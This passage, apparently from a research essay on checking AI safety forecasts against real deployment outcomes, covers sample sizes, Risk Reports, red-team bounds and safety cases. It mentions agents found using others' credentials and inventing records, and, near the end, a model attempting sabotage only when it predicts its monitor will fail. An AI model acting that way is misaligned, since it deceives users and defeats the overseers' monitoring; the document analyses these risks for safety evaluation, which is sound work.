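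Dividing the results more finely leaves fewer cases in each group. Eighteen cases spread over two domains and four weeks average about two per group, which is too few to show a trend. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for medicine of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome category. If 10 in every 100,000 conversations are cases, collecting 100 cases takes a million conversations. A small supplier can still publish the counts for every group so that others can combine them with later periods, but it should name in advance the comparisons it will draw conclusions from. Otherwise it can search dozens of groups for one that looks good.

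### What developers and reviewers publish now

Developers already publish some of these fields in system cards, usually when they release a model. A card names the model and describes the tests, and some cards include forecasts, such as OpenAI's estimates of forbidden content for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6.2 describe tests of whether agents get around restrictions, mislead users or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. But a card published on release day cannot include outcomes from general use, and many cards leave out basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

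In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report covers all publicly released models and some internal ones. Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report, and publish a separate analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, is an example of an analysis of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview.

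A report's coverage date can exclude a model that people are already using. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August that covered the period to 15 July. Its coverage ended before the release of Opus 5, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The Next Web says the report also disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractor chats for eleven months from May 2025. A version history that listed the safeguards for each group of users might have exposed this gap sooner.

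The policy does not require Anthropic to compare earlier numerical forecasts with outcomes. The overall ratings would be hard to check anyway, because "low" and "very low" do not correspond to published rates.

Independent reviews add an outside judgement of the developer's reasoning. Anthropic published its pilot report with an internal review and one by METR (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states its scope clearly, covering Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models and explicitly excluding Mythos Preview. But reviewers of a developer's argument cannot report outcomes unless they can see records of real use.

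| Field | System cards | Anthropic's Risk Reports | Independent reviews | OpenAI's deployment simulation study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Yes | Yes, for several models at once | Yes, in METR's review | Yes |
| Period covered | Tests before release | Up to a coverage date | That of the report under review | Exact sampling dates |
| Numerical forecast | Sometimes | Not required | Not usually | Yes |
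| Outcomes after release | No | Incidents and changes in safeguards | Only with access to records | Yes |
| Error of the forecast | No | Not required | No | Yes, by category |
| Expiry | Not usually | New report within six months | Not usually | None |

OpenAI's study comes closest to period-specific validation, but it has no expiry date, and its weekly rates leave out GPT-5.4, the model in its main test.

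### Privacy, secrecy and gaming

Developers can publish outcomes without exposing their users' conversations, because the report needs only totals. OpenAI's researchers published rates for 20 categories without releasing any conversations. The supplier can also merge groups so small that someone might identify a customer. Conversations that users keep out of the sample for privacy may differ from the rest, so the supplier should list its exclusions and not extend the result to them.

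Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a detailed description of a failure could help attackers and traffic figures could help competitors. Anthropic gives both misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for redactions in its report on Mythos Preview, and it made the redacted text available to an internal Stress-Testing Team. For Risk Reports on models capable of automating AI research, its policy requires external review if redactions would prevent outsiders from judging the conclusions. At least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly on the redactions. A supplier could do the same with its grading instructions and failure examples, while publishing the sample size and the counts.

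A published measure also gives the supplier a reason to improve the number without improving the behaviour. The supplier could file several forecasts and publish the best, or train the system until its improper promises take a form the grader misses. Van Calster and colleagues similarly worry that when medical journals require an external validation, researchers may report only a favourable one. Registration helps if the supplier has to publish every result it registered.

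The choice of score also affects what suppliers forecast. If readers only check whether the outcome stayed below the forecast, a supplier that expects 10 cases will do better by forecasting 20. The scoring rule in OpenAI's study removes this incentive because a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the rate it expects.

Scoring rules cannot prevent a supplier from using a lenient grader. An outside reviewer could check the 18 flagged conversations for false alarms, but missed cases are harder to find because, at the observed rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has less than a one-in-five chance of containing a case. The reviewer could instead plant 100 known examples among the conversations, without telling the supplier what the examples look like, and count how many the grader catches.

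### Results that arrive late

Frequent model releases may make the results look useless. OpenAI's data for GPT-5.1 begin on 12 November 2025, and its data for GPT-5.2 begin on 11 December. A measurement window that closed 21 days after GPT-5.1's release would have ended about a week before GPT-5.2 arrived.

The results can still improve the next forecast if the method makes the same error each time. In OpenAI's published rates, the forecast for harassment was too low for three models in a row, by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7. If the researchers had multiplied the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of the previous two factors, they would have predicted about 68 cases per 100,000 instead of 36.5, which is closer to the actual rate of 63.4.

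This correction does not work in general. Nine categories of forbidden content have published figures for each release, and the correction would have improved the GPT-5.4 forecast in four of them and made it worse in five. For violent wrongdoing, it would have turned an almost perfect forecast into one more than twice the real rate. Two earlier releases are too few to separate a lasting bias from chance, which is a reason to keep publishing results even for outdated models.

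### Withheld models and blocked replies

Some models never produce public outcomes because their developers don't release them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. If developers tend to withhold models with bad forecasts, the public record will consist mainly of models with good forecasts.

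Choosing which version to release by its forecast can distort the apparent accuracy of even an unbiased method. Suppose that two candidate versions would both misbehave 10 times per 100,000 conversations, but chance errors produce forecasts of 7 and 13. The supplier releases the version with the forecast of 7 and then observes 10. The method will look too optimistic, because the other version was not released and nobody can see that its forecast was too high.

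The supplier should list the forecasts for withheld versions and mark their public outcomes as missing. If staff use a withheld version, their conversations can validate a forecast about internal use, but not one about public use.

A released model's record doesn't show what would have happened without its safeguards. Similarly, in medicine, if a risk model identifies high-risk patients and doctors treat them successfully, fewer patients die than the model predicted. The prediction may have been correct for untreated patients, but nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

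In the refund example, suppose the system writes 40 improper promises per 100,000 conversations and a filter blocks 22, so customers see 18. If the supplier makes the filter stricter so that it blocks 30, customers will see 10. That will match the forecast exactly, even though the model behaves as it did before. Publishing both blocked and delivered cases would make this clear. Blocked cases are still an imperfect guide to what the model would do without the filter, since a user may give up or rephrase the request after a block.

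For minor harms, the supplier could let the filter record a small random share of cases without blocking them, and have a person correct any mistakes afterwards. This would be irresponsible for requests for help with weapons, so the supplier could instead rerun those conversations in an isolated environment without the filter. That would only provide evidence from a simulation, with the kinds of errors already found in simulations of deployment.

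### When no cases appear

Some harms are serious enough to matter even if they occur in only one in 10 million conversations. A service with 10 million conversations a day would average one such case a day. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that a failure this rare is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million conversations. The chance that it would appear is about 10%.

Finding no cases does provide an upper bound. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no cases in N trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

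p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

To bound a rate at one in 10 million, an evaluator needs about 30 million trials with no cases. Any higher rate would produce at least one case in that many trials more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. At 100,000 conversations every four weeks, the refund supplier would need 23 years to run 30 million trials.

Kaur uses the same calculation to work out which claims a clean red-team test can support. (In a red-team test, people or programs try to make a model misbehave.) A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. This is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, since a model with that rate would produce a clean result only 0.5% of the time. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce one 59% of the time.

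Kaur also calculates how many trials it takes for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold towards a model with half a given harm rate. The figures for one in 10 million follow from the same formulas:

| Harm rate | Trials for a 95% upper bound | Trials to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |
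| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 46 million |

The formula is old, as Kaur acknowledges, and the harm rates are assumed rather than measured for particular models. The sample sizes are minimums. If the grader catches only half of all cases, the evaluator needs twice as many trials. Prompts written from the same template, like bugs from the same repository, are not independent. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1.9 to get the effective number.

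The bound also applies only to the kind of inputs tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Even 30 million clean results on such prompts would not bound the rate among ordinary users without an argument connecting the prompts to those users' queries. The results would not bound the rate among real attackers either, whose prompts Kaur did not have.

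### Stratified sampling and safety cases

An evaluator can reduce the number of trials by concentrating on conversations where the harm is most likely, a method known as stratified sampling. If a share w₁ of conversations is high-risk and the rest, w₂, is ordinary, the overall rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is high-risk and that the harm never occurs in the others. No cases in 30,000 high-risk trials would bound p₁ at one in 10,000, and therefore p at one in 10 million. The evaluator would need a thousandth of the trials.

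The saving depends on assuming that p₂ is zero. If the evaluator tests a million ordinary conversations and finds no cases, the upper bound for that group is still three in a million, 30 times the target. The classifier that identifies high-risk conversations may also miss some. OpenAI's researchers propose stratified sampling for future versions of deployment simulation, but warn that old conversations may not trigger failures caused by a model's new tools.

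OpenAI also has AI agents search for failures by changing tasks and adapting to the model's responses. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. Such a search shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

If such a search finds nothing, its value depends on how likely it was to succeed against a dangerous model and against an acceptable one. In Kaur's example, a search succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed search multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. An evaluator would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get the same shift for a harm rate of one in 1,000. To measure the 90% figure, the evaluator has to run the search on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never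 report the result.

The campaign also has to be good enough to show what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software weaknesses. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, can combine several kinds of evidence about a harm too rare to measure directly. Suppose that a model does not attempt sabotage in any of 300,000 ordinary tasks, which bounds the rate of attempts at one in 100,000. In a separate test, a monitor catches all 300 staged attempts, which bounds its failure rate at one in 100. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one undetected sabotage attempt per 10 million tasks. This takes about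 300,000 trials, whereas testing for undetected sabotage directly would take 30 million. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is about 90%.

The calculation assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones. A model that attempted sabotage only when it predicted that the monitor would fail would violate this assumption. If the monitor missed every real attempt, the rate of undetected sabotage could be as high as one in 100,000, a hundred times the claimed limit. The 300,000 ordinary tasks would also offer less assurance than they seem to, because the monitor might have missed attempts in them. The safety case should therefore list this assumption among its expiry conditions and lapse if anyone later finds an attempt that the monitor missed.
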